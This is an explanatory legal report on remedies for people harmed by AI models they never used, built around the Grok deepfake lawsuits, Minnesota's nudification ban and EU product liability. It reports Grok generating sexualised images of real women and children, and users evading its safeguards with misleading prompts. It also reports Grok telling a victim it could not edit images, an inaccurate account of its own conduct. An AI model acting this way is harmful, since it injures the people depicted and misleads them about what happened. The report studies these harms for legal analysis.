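# Remedies for people harmed by an AI model they never used

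## Who is harmed without using the model, and what a remedy must do

Third-party harm from artificial intelligence is injury to someone who did not use the AI system that helped to cause it. A stranger can use an image generator to make a pornographic picture of a woman. A caller can use a clone of a daughter's voice to trick her parents out of their savings. A chatbot can tell one person that another is a criminal, and someone planning an attack can ask a chatbot for advice. The remedies for these third parties, or non-users, come from a patchwork of laws, most of them older than the technology, and from any complaint procedures the companies choose to run.

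Some figures exist on intimate deepfakes, which are realistic intimate images of real people made or altered with AI without their consent. In mid-2023, Umbach, Henry and Beard surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025). About 8% said that someone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way. That includes photo editing without AI, and an earlier survey by Umbach that asked specifically about deepfakes found only 1.2%. Both numbers are old for this technology. RAINN, the largest anti-sexual-violence organisation in the United States, reports in *Protect Victims*, a handout for Minnesota legislators, that sixteen websites offering nudify tools had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. These tools turn an ordinary photograph of a person into an intimate deepfake.

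### One picture, four parties

The same handout quotes a survivor, Mallory Jones. A man used AI to turn photographs from her Instagram page into intimate deepfakes, which he posted on several pornography sites with her face and name. She didn't find out for more than seven months. Each picture drew hundreds of thousands of views.

The man is the user, the person who gives the model its instructions. The company that makes or runs the model is the provider. The pornography sites are platforms, services on which people post or send content. Instagram, which had no part in making the pictures, is also a platform. Jones is the harmed person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that an AI system is not a legal person under current US tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Nobody can sue it and it cannot pay, so a court has to attribute its actions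 to a human being or a company.

Real chains are often more complicated. The firm that runs a chatbot may have rented the model from another firm, as Microsoft did when it built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. The two firms can agree by contract who bears which risk, but the harmed person has no say in that contract. In other cases, one company fills two places in the chain. RAINN told the legislators about a social media site whose users could edit an image with AI and post it in one click, which makes the site's owner both provider and platform. This matters because US law treats hosting someone else's picture very differently from making one.

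### What having no account changes

Users accept the provider's terms when they open an account. These terms often limit what the company will pay, and some require arbitration, a private procedure that replaces court and usually rules out class actions. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a non-user can normally go to court, alone or with others. For example, children are suing xAI over sexual images that its Grok model allegedly made from their photographs. This advantage shrinks if the harmed person has an account for an unrelated purpose, because the company can then argue that its terms cover the dispute.

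But a non-user has no customer channel. Support forms tend to assume an account, and the person in the picture has no conversation to attach. She also can't see the provider's logs of who asked for what and when. A user who gets a dangerous answer can take a screenshot of the exchange, but Jones had only the finished pictures, and a picture doesn't always show which model made it. If it doesn't, she can't tell which provider to write to or which country it is in. US lawyers sometimes get around this by suing a "John Doe" and asking the court to order a platform to hand over the account records. This costs money, and it works only if the platform kept records and is within the court's reach.

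A person has standing if the law or a procedure allows them to bring a complaint. A company can deny people standing without any law by putting its complaint form behind a login. Legislatures grant standing when they write a private right of action into a statute, which allows the injured person, and not only the state, to sue.

Notice to a company is a report of a harm. A company that has received one can no longer claim ignorance of the reported picture or user. A company can also give notice to the harmed person, who may not know that anything has happened. Such notice could have helped Jones seven months earlier.

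Recourse is what a complaint can obtain, such as removal, correction, money, a court order or an explanation. A person who has standing and gives proper notice may still get only an automated acknowledgement.

What should recourse achieve? There are five jobs a remedy may do:

- Stop the harm. A platform takes the picture down, or a judge issues an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
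- Correct it. This matters most for false statements, where deletion leaves everyone who read the lie still believing it.
- Compensate it. One of the women who testified in Minnesota missed two months of work and went into debt.
- Identify the wrongdoer, usually from a platform's account records or a provider's logs.
- Prevent a repetition, by closing the user's account or changing the tool so that it refuses the request.

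These goals can conflict. A platform that deletes the picture and the account together stops the harm but may destroy the best evidence of who caused it. Removal also doesn't prevent someone from making another picture. Elliston Berry, another survivor whom RAINN quotes, fears both that the old images will resurface and that someone could easily make them again.

### The law a non-user can call on

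Negligence is carelessness for which the law makes someone pay damages. In the United States, according to Nguyen and colleagues, it generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damage. Suppose a builder leaves an open trench across a pavement, and a woman falls in and breaks her wrist. She has no contract with him, but he had a duty to take reasonable care toward anyone walking past. He breached it by not putting up a barrier, which would have prevented her injury. When an AI model harms someone who never used it, much of the dispute is over duty. The provider of an image model can foresee that some users will use it against real people, but courts have long been reluctant to hold one party liable for failing to control another unless the two have a special relationship.

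Causation is harder to prove when a wrongdoer stands between the maker and the victim. Courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test) and whether harm of that kind was a predictable result (the foreseeability test). Suppose a garage leaves a customer's car in the street overnight with the key in it, and a thief takes the car and hits a cyclist. The garage will argue that the theft was a superseding cause, a later act that shifts legal responsibility away from the garage. US courts have ruled both ways in such cases, depending largely on how predictable the theft was. A company that advertises a nudify tool with "Undress Any Girl You Want", a slogan that RAINN quoted to the legislators, can hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable. The provider of a general-purpose model with many harmless uses can make that claim more convincingly,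 at least until reports of abuse start to arrive.

Product liability makes a maker liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. In its strict form, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts once allowed only buyers and users to bring such claims. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court extended them to bystanders, in a case where a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft swerved into another vehicle. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, if anything, because a buyer can at least inspect the car or choose a reputable maker. That reasoning fits non-users of AI fairly well, but US lawyers and courts dispute whether a model or its output is a "product". The harmed person must also identify a defect, and the provider may reply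 that the tool did exactly what a malicious user told it to do. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses part of this problem by counting software as a product.

Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, shields online services from being treated as the publisher of content that others provide. If a man posts on a neighbourhood forum that the baker poisons his customers, the baker can sue the man but generally not the forum. Someone who seeks damages in a US court over a picture that a site merely hosted will usually face the same strong defence. It is much less certain whether the law protects AI providers, because it covers information provided by someone else, and a provider whose model generates a picture looks more like its author than its host. Providers can answer that the user supplied the photograph and the idea. A company that both generates and hosts an image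 may therefore be shielded for hosting it but not for making it.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives the person the data is about (the data subject) rights against the body that decides how to use it (the controller), even if they have no contract with each other. If a credit agency records a debt against the wrong man, he can demand a copy of the data it holds about him, have errors corrected, sometimes have data erased, and complain to a national regulator without hiring a lawyer, even if he has never dealt with the agency. The regulator can fine the agency, but he doesn't receive the fine and has to claim any compensation separately. It is much less clear how these rights apply to a model, which has no file under his name to correct.

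### Why suing the user is often not enough

The user is the obvious person to sue, and legislators keep trying to make that easier. *Survivors urge the House to Pass the DEFIANCE Act at Advocacy Day* (2026), from the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an advocacy group, describes a federal bill that the group wrote with members of Congress and survivors. The bill would give victims of intimate deepfakes a private right of action against those who create, share, publish or solicit them. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, and it was still pending in the House on 1 September. But a right to sue is little use if the harmed person cannot identify the user, reach them or collect damages from them.

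More than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The memorandum, filed in August to defend the state's ban on nudify tools, uses the figure to argue that not every victim can sue after the event. The only authority it cites for the figure is written testimony that Sandi Johnson, RAINN's senior legislative policy counsel, gave to a Minnesota House committee on 26 March 2026. Johnson used the figure to argue that criminal laws aimed at the distributor are ineffective, but she cited no study. The handout filed with her testimony lists sources but does not include the figure, and neither does RAINN's *Facts & Statistics*, updated in September 2026. RAINN's *Tech-Enabled Sexual Abuse Laws* makes a similar point, that online anonymity makes perpetrators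 hard to catch, but gives no number.

The best survey evidence comes from Umbach and colleagues, who asked the 3,189 respondents reporting any image-based abuse about their most significant experience. Most perpetrators were people the victim knew, and almost half were current or former partners. The three women who testified in Minnesota also knew the man who had targeted them.

I would not be quick to flip the claim around, though — 

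the survey leaves real room for strangers. It covers secret filming, stolen pictures and threats as well as fabricated images. A partner is well placed to misuse a real intimate photograph, whereas a nudify tool needs only a clothed one from a public page. And people who have not discovered the images cannot report them: for seven months Jones would have answered "no". The share of deepfake victims who cannot identify the user is unknown, and "more than half" is an assertion without a published basis.

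Knowing the user's name doesn't guarantee a remedy either. If the user lives abroad, the harmed person may have to sue there, or win at home and then ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. If the user has no money, compensation depends on whether anyone else is liable and how the law divides damages among those responsible.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. If the rich defendant were a model provider and the poorer one a user, proportionate liability would make each pay only for its own share. The provider would owe $1,000, and the victim would have to recover the other $98,000 from the user. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $99,000 from the provider. Many US states use compromises that depend on whether a party's fault reaches 50% or 51%.

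The victim's own 1% of the fault can matter even more. A handful of US states keep contributory negligence, a rule under which any fault on the victim's side bars her from recovering anything. Someone who never touched the system could still be at fault. One of the four scenarios that Nguyen and colleagues gave to 199 mock jurors was a fake kidnapping in which Mrs V's TikTok videos had made it possible to clone a voice and Mr V had failed to verify the story. Across all four scenarios, 36% of the jurors put some blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the share is calculated, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of going wholly to the company that deployed the system.

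The participants read a paragraph online, with no trial or deliberation, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. Shifting blame in this direction would still hurt a harmed person when the user has no money, because she could not collect the user's share and any share assigned to her would be deducted from her award. Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception that would impose joint and several liability on anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. She could then collect from the provider what the user cannot pay, provided she first shows that the provider was at fault.

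## The Grok class action: suing the company that made the model

Several groups of harmed people are trying to make a provider pay for what its users did with its model. The provider is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which joined his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and has called itself SpaceXAI since July. Its chatbot, Grok, has an account on X, a social network that belongs to the same corporate group, so the group is both provider and platform. An X user can tag @grok in a post and ask it to alter a photograph, and Grok posts the result as a public reply.

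### December 2025 and January 2026

xAI released an image and video generator in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. On X itself, only paying users could have Grok edit pictures until 24 December, when xAI opened the feature to everyone, according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for a woman whose photograph Grok had altered. Users soon began asking Grok to put women into bikinis. In the first week of January the requests moved on to transparent bikinis and sexual poses. Musk joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, as CyberScoop's *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes* (2026) recounts.

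Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and the New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, used a statistical model and put the sexualised share at 65%, or just over three million images. Part of the gap comes from what each counted. The Center included images of men and children and covered eleven days, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI for a group of minors. The Center must also have started from a larger total than the Times did, because 65% of 4.4 million is less than 2.9 million. The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children, or about one every 41 seconds.

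These are counts of images, not victims. Some of the images may show invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves, and the same woman may appear in many of them.

On 8 January xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, which the lawyers at Berger Montague call profiteering. The restriction probably cut the number of sexualised images a lot, but it clearly didn't end the abuse. Researchers estimated that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour the next day, while the Center's estimate averages more than 11,000 sexualised images an hour. The comparison is rough because the methods differ. The lawyers cite the lower figure to argue that requests did not slow down. A week after the restriction, xAI announced that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people into revealing or sexual pictures in some places. According to the complaint, this limited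 such pictures in the United Kingdom but not in the United States.

### Three X users and South Carolina Roe

Berger Montague filed the suit, *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, on 23 January 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It began with one plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina who had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, with nothing to mark it as fake. X refused to remove it when she first reported it. She also complained to Grok, which replied that it could not edit images and apologised for what was happening to her. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, cautions that such chatbot answers are unreliable. The plaintiff kept reporting the picture several times a day, and X removed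 it on the third day. By then more than a hundred people had seen it and she had lost about five hours' pay.

She brought eleven claims. Two allege that Grok is a defective product, and a third alleges negligence. Most of the rest concern her privacy, her likeness and the false impression that she had posed for the picture. Some of the claims would not pay much. For example, California's statute on commercial use of a person's likeness would give her $750 or her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. She also wants an injunction, and an order that xAI identify its other victims under the court's supervision and pay them. That order could matter a great deal to someone like Mallory Jones, because people can't sue over a picture they don't know about.

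The lawyers had amended the complaint by the start of May, and four people are now suing under pseudonyms. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes the other three. Ohio Doe posted a photograph on 1 January and says Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. New Jersey Doe, a man, posted a shirtless photograph on 4 January and found two altered images the next day. South Carolina Roe learned on 26 February that police had arrested her father on charges related to child sexual abuse material. She alleges he had used Grok to turn images of her as a minor into sexual images of the two of them. He did not share them on X.

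The court has not yet ruled on whether xAI is liable. On 30 July it refused xAI's request to make the plaintiffs use their real names, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Without that protection, anyone suing over an intimate deepfake would have to attach her name to it in a public record. On 28 September, Judge P. Casey Pitts declined xAI's requests to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

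xAI's argument for Texas relied on X's terms of service, which since November 2024 have required users to bring their suits in the northern part of that state. xAI said the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of updated terms and then kept using their accounts. It added that three judges in the same Californian district had already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which. They also pointed out that New Jersey Doe opened his account in 2009, under terms that did not bind him to later changes.

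Other judges have split on similar requests. In August another judge in the district, Beth Labson Freeman, refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas because xAI had not shown him its terms conspicuously enough, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. But Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has so far failed to keep her case out of Texas. She sued in New York over nude pictures that Grok allegedly made of her, and in July a judge there refused to halt the transfer, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

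This argument does not apply to Roe, who is not alleged to be an X user, so xAI cannot cite any click of hers. In most other ways she is worse off than the X users, who found the pictures within days and had a reporting button, which eventually worked for at least one of them. Roe found out only after an arrest, and there was nothing on X to take down. The lawsuit also fit her badly at first, because the class that Berger Montague proposed in January consisted of people in deepfakes "created and disseminated by Grok". Claims such as defamation also depend on someone having shown the picture to others, so Roe's case against xAI has to rest mainly on the making of the images.

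### Was Grok defectively designed?

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan rather than a fault in a single copy. US courts mostly use two tests for design defects. California accepts either test, and the plaintiffs want its law applied to the whole class.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This test is awkward for a non-user like Roe, because the consumer in her case was her father, and on her account Grok gave him what he wanted. Her best answer is probably to point to xAI's own rules. The company's terms forbid users to undress real people or sexualise children, and a published safety prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives along with a user's request) directs Grok not to create child sexual abuse material. An ordinary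 person who knew of those rules would expect Grok to refuse. Californian courts also reserve this test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience, and a judge may well decide that the safety of an image model is a matter for experts.

The risk-benefit test weighs a design's dangers against its advantages, and the result depends largely on whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to justify the design. South Carolina's courts use only this test and require the plaintiff to prove that there was a feasible alternative. Berger Montague pleaded South Carolina law as a fallback, so Roe may have to meet that state's harder standard.

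She can point to several alternatives. According to the complaint, OpenAI and Google remove sexual and abusive material from their image generators' training data, which makes the models less likely to produce it. Many companies hire outside testers to try to get past the safeguards before release. A prompt filter can block a suspicious request before the model runs, and an image classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it. The lawyers allege that xAI skipped these steps or did them badly.

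These safeguards would not all have helped Roe equally. Adult plaintiffs can rely heavily on a line in Grok's published instructions, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content". Grok did have an instruction against sexual images of children, so Roe needs to show that an instruction alone was not enough. Lieff Cabraser's lawyers allege that xAI had also told the model to assume "good intent" when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl". A prompt filter is also weak because a user can phrase the request indirectly, according to a complaint that abuse survivors filed against xAI in August (CyberScoop, *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*, 2026). An image classifier looks more promising, since it examines the picture regardless of what the user typed. Two of Berger Montague's proposed changes, barring Grok from posting deepfakes publicly and letting it delete its posts on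 request, would not have helped Roe.

xAI's announcement in January that Grok would stop making such edits in some countries is useful evidence that a safer design was feasible. The federal rules of evidence don't let a plaintiff use a later fix to prove that the original was defective, but she can use it to prove feasibility if the company disputes that.

The claim that with proper safeguards the deepfakes "would never have been created" goes too far. No filter catches everything, and xAI can argue that a determined abuser would have succeeded anyway or used another tool. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports an allegation in the minors' suit that one plaintiff's stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If this is true, safeguards do affect what abusers can get, and some abusers look for the tool with the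 fewest safeguards, which partly answers xAI's argument.

Roe's case is therefore stronger on risk and benefit than on consumer expectations. She would still have to persuade the court that Grok is a product at all. The most encouraging precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a Florida federal court refused to dismiss claims over a minor's conversations with a chatbot, although that minor was a user. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found it plausible that the makers owed a duty of care based on foreseeable risks. Roe's type of injury is another obstacle, because product liability developed around physical injury and property damage, and US courts are wary of awarding damages for distress alone.

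### Did someone else provide the picture?

xAI may be able to block even a good product claim with Section 230, if the pictures count as "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A picture can therefore have two providers, and xAI loses the shield if it is one of them.

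The case for xAI starts with the user, who chose the photograph and asked for the change. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has protected services when people use their neutral tools unlawfully, unless the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. xAI used very similar wording in a court filing, calling Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Tech Brew, *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, 2026). Musk has also said that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content" (Gizmodo, *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*). If a court agreed that generating a picture is like uploading one, xAI would be merely a host. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep stretching Section 230 as far as possible to protect platforms.

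On the other side, the magazine Reason published the argument that a chatbot is itself the content provider when it answers. This seems right for intimate deepfakes, because the model supplies the part that makes the picture unlawful. A father who gives Grok an ordinary photograph of his daughter has provided nothing illegal except his request. Someone using a photo editor has to paint the body himself, whereas Grok's user describes what he wants and the model generates every pixel. xAI can reply that the request made the result sexual. But under the statute, a company is a content provider even if it is responsible for the content only "in part", and it is hard to see how the maker of all the new content in a picture could fall below that.

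Courts have started to deny Section 230 protection for content that a company's own generative AI helped write. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, compares two March rulings on Facebook ads. In *Bouck*, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the ads' wording. In *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithm had amplified ads, Meta kept its protection. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost, because the court later held that federal securities law displaced their claims.

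Roe could also argue that her claim doesn't treat xAI as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash, because the claim concerned the app's design and not anybody's post. Roe's pictures never appeared on X, so her claim is about design in much the same sense. A plaintiff who wants damages because X left a picture up for three days has a harder time making this argument.

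In August, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) held for a Ninth Circuit panel in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to give it Section 230 protection. If Judge Pitts refuses xAI the same protection, the company will probably have to pay for the exchange of evidence, and perhaps a trial, before an appeal court considers the question.

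### The minors' suits and Masha's Law

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in the same court on 16 March. A man had obtained photographs of them, some from social media, and used a phone app to turn them into sexual images and videos. He then traded these online for sexual material showing other children. The teenagers allege that the app ran on Grok under a licence from xAI, so the man may never have dealt with xAI. The images and videos are now in the database of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of such material, and the teenagers will receive a notification whenever the files turn up in a criminal case.

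In July two more plaintiffs joined, one from Wyoming and one from Wisconsin. The suit now also names Stability AI, which releases open-weight image models that anyone can download and run. The Wyoming plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images from a photograph of her at age eleven. xAI sent the national center a tip, but she says it included only the original, innocent photograph, and that the company did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address information that would have identified him. The stepfather killed himself days after investigators traced and seized the material, which leaves his estate and the companies as possible defendants.

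The minors can sue under Masha's Law, a federal statute first passed in 2006 for people who were victims of certain federal sex crimes as children. They can recover their actual losses or a fixed $150,000 each, plus legal fees. The fixed sum means they don't have to put a dollar value on the harm, and it is 200 times the $750 minimum under California's likeness statute. Lieff Cabraser estimates that the class includes thousands of minors. Two thousand successful claims at the fixed sum would total $300 million before fees. Adults have no clear federal equivalent while the DEFIANCE Act is pending in the House.

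The law covers altered pictures because the federal definition of child pornography includes images modified so that an identifiable child appears to be engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Many of the bikini pictures would probably not qualify. The plaintiffs will also have to tie xAI itself to one of the listed crimes, most of which require knowledge. The man who used the app clearly knew what he was making, but it is less obvious that xAI knew what its servers were producing for a customer of its customer. The plaintiffs therefore stress that xAI promoted the spicy mode and left out safeguards that its competitors had.

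Section 230 has an exception for some sex-trafficking claims, which the minors have also brought, but none for claims under Masha's Law. Courts have used Section 230 to dismiss claims against sites that only hosted abuse images, so whether the minors can recover the $150,000 may depend on whether xAI counts as a maker of the pictures.

The survivors who sued in August also rely on Masha's Law, but for a different injury. The lead plaintiff's abuser filmed her before she was old enough for school, and her images have circulated since at least the early 2000s. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on them, and that known hash values of the old files (digital fingerprints that identify a particular file) have shown up in deepfakes Grok made. That is odd, because a newly generated picture would not normally share a fingerprint with an old one. Matches would be better evidence that copies of the original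 files were on X. Those copies could have ended up in the training data, since xAI's terms allow it to train on what people post there.

### xAI's suit against a user

On 14 July xAI sued one of its users, a man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026), it is one of the first cases in which an AI company has sued a user for allegedly making explicit material with its system. xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service and wrote misleading prompts to get past Grok's safeguards. It also wants him to pay for the lawsuits that his victims bring against xAI, citing an indemnity clause in those terms that requires users to cover certain company losses.

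An indemnity from the user would not necessarily hurt the victims. If they won against xAI, the company would pay them and then try to recover the money from him, so xAI would bear the risk that he has none. But if xAI had a large legal bill, it would compete with the victims for whatever he owns. The contract gives the victims no right to be paid.

xAI reported in its filing that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the national center, which led to at least 244 arrests. These numbers support its claim that it takes enforcement seriously, but they also make it very hard for xAI to argue in the other cases that it could not foresee this kind of use, at least once the reports began to accumulate.

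xAI gives the victims the same answer, that users generated the images and the company did not. The suits were still pending on 11 November, when Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reviewed them. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of them by early December.

### The same facts under European product law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, would settle some of the questions still open in California. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the pictures made last winter. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that did not mention software. But the new directive would apply if xAI released a new version of Grok in 2027 and a father in Lyon did with it what Roe's father allegedly did.

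His daughter would not have to argue about whether Grok is a product, because the directive covers AI systems, including those that people use over the internet. (It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could matter for open-weight models.) Any natural person who suffers a covered injury can claim, with or without an account. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect, so she would not have to address what her father expected. xAI could still argue that criminal misuse is not a use it had to design for. If the court found a defect, however, the father's part in the harm would not reduce what xAI owed her, because the directive rules out such a reduction where a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.

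The court could also help her get evidence from xAI. Once she had presented enough to make her claim plausible, it could order the company to disclose relevant material, such as test results or records of what Grok's filters did. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If xAI failed to comply, the court would presume that Grok was defective, and xAI would have to prove otherwise. US plaintiffs can usually demand documents once their case survives the early motions, but in much of Europe claimants have had few ways to see a company's internal files.

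The difficulty is that the directive covers only certain losses. These are death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for things people use only for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". People can be compensated for suffering only if it results from one of these kinds of damage and national law allows it. According to the preamble, an infringement of privacy or a purely financial loss does not by itself create liability under the directive.

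Humiliation may fall outside the directive because it is not an illness. The South Carolina woman whose suit began the class action described shock, panic and disgust, and lost five hours' pay. Unless a doctor diagnosed a recognised condition, she would probably get nothing, not even the pay. One of the Tennessee teenagers, who cannot sleep without medical intervention according to her lawyers, would have a much better chance. This is rather arbitrary, since two people can suffer the same violation and only the one who becomes ill has a claim.

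Privacy law has no such threshold. In England, where the directive does not apply, courts can award damages for distress without a diagnosis. The Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI there in June for breach of data-protection law and misuse of private information. In July she also asked for an order barring Grok from generating sexualised images of her without her consent, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). That order would protect only her, unlike Minnesota's ban on nudify tools or an Amsterdam court's order.

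## Minnesota and Amsterdam: forbidding the tool to make the image

In June 2024 Jessica Guistolise learned that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and used AI to turn it into pornographic pictures and videos. He was a former roommate of her husband. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Molly Kelly, who was six months pregnant when she found out, knew him as her husband's best friend. Megan Hurley went into debt partly because she was helping to identify and notify the other women, some of whom therefore learned about the pictures from another person he had harmed.

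The three women testified to a Minnesota House committee in February 2026, and the Minnesota Attorney General relied on their accounts when xAI challenged the law that followed. Since 2023, section 604.32 of Minnesota's statutes has let a person depicted in an intimate deepfake sue someone who disseminates it knowing that she did not consent. To sue under it, the women would have to prove that the man had shown the pictures to somebody. Hurley told the committee that the images of her would be online forever, but the testimony the state quotes does not identify a site or a recipient, and Guistolise does not know where hers are. If he kept them on his own computer, she has no claim under section 604.32. Guistolise still looks around restaurants wondering who has seen them, and she expects to have to tell future employers.

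One reason to require dissemination is that a picture nobody else sees can't damage a reputation. xAI also argues that making an image and sharing it raise different interests. The state replied that the injury to a woman's dignity and privacy happens when the tool makes the picture. It added that Grok disseminates every picture it makes by delivering it to the user who asked for it. That argument would not be enough for a claim under section 604.32, because the company running an automated service rarely knows whether the woman in a photograph consented.

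### The 2026 ban

Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 for *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology*, chapter 72 of the 2026 session laws. The act, which took effect on 1 August, created section 325E.91 and prohibits the tool regardless of what the user later does with the picture.

To "nudify" is to alter or generate an image or video so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted. The act borrows its definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. xAI objects that this definition covers pictures without any nudity. The state largely accepts that reading but argues that a swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo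 is in a different position from a fully clothed man whom software puts into one. On that reading, the ban would cover many of the Grok bikini pictures that probably fall outside Masha's Law.

The act forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service to let users nudify an image with it, or to do it for them. It also bans advertising such a service. The act does not bind users. If the women's friend had made the pictures after it took effect, the company that ran his tool would have broken the law, but he would not have. The act applies whatever the company knew or intended, and it has no exception for cases where the person in the picture consented.

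The only exemption is for services that require the user's "technical skill", meaning a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment. This protects people who work by hand in a photo editor. A skilled forger can humiliate someone just as badly as a nudify tool can, so the exemption makes sense only if the main problem is how easy the tools are to use. Kelly told the committee that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and have a pornographic deepfake before the next lesson. However, a provider that adds filters could argue that its service is exempt because only a user with real technological skill can get past them. A court would probably resist that reading, but the text does not clearly exclude it.

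The person depicted can sue whoever violated the ban for up to three times her actual damages, including those for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages, an injunction and her legal fees. She doesn't need a diagnosis, which the European Union's new product liability rules require for psychological harm, or proof that anyone shared the picture. If she lives in Minnesota, she can sue in her own county. But she has to find out which tool made the picture, which may require the user to confess or police to examine his computer.

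The act does not help Guistolise, Kelly or Hurley with the pictures they testified about. It applies only to claims that arise on or after 1 August 2026, more than two years after Guistolise learned of hers.

The attorney general can also seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The harmed person receives none of this money, which goes first to the state's general fund and then, through grants, to organisations that help crime victims. Those organisations can spend it on things like hotel stays and staff wages.

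### Is a ban on the tool a ban on speech?

xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government. US courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state must then prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest, and most laws fail. A law that is neutral about content faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to survive. It must serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

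xAI does not dispute that the state may act against people who spread fake nudes of others without their consent. Its complaint is about everything else the ban covers. An adult cannot ask Grok for a realistic nude of herself. A satirist cannot use it to turn a male politician into a shirtless strongman, and the act has no exception for journalism, art, medicine or education. xAI also objects that a provider is liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces the rule. The penalty gives this objection some force. If each image counts as one use, 100,000 images could cost a provider $50 billion. SpaceX has set aside a little over half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, including those over Grok, and about a thousand images at the maximum rate would use that up. A judge could impose much less, but a provider that can't predict the figure has a strong reason to block lawful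 pictures along with the unlawful ones.

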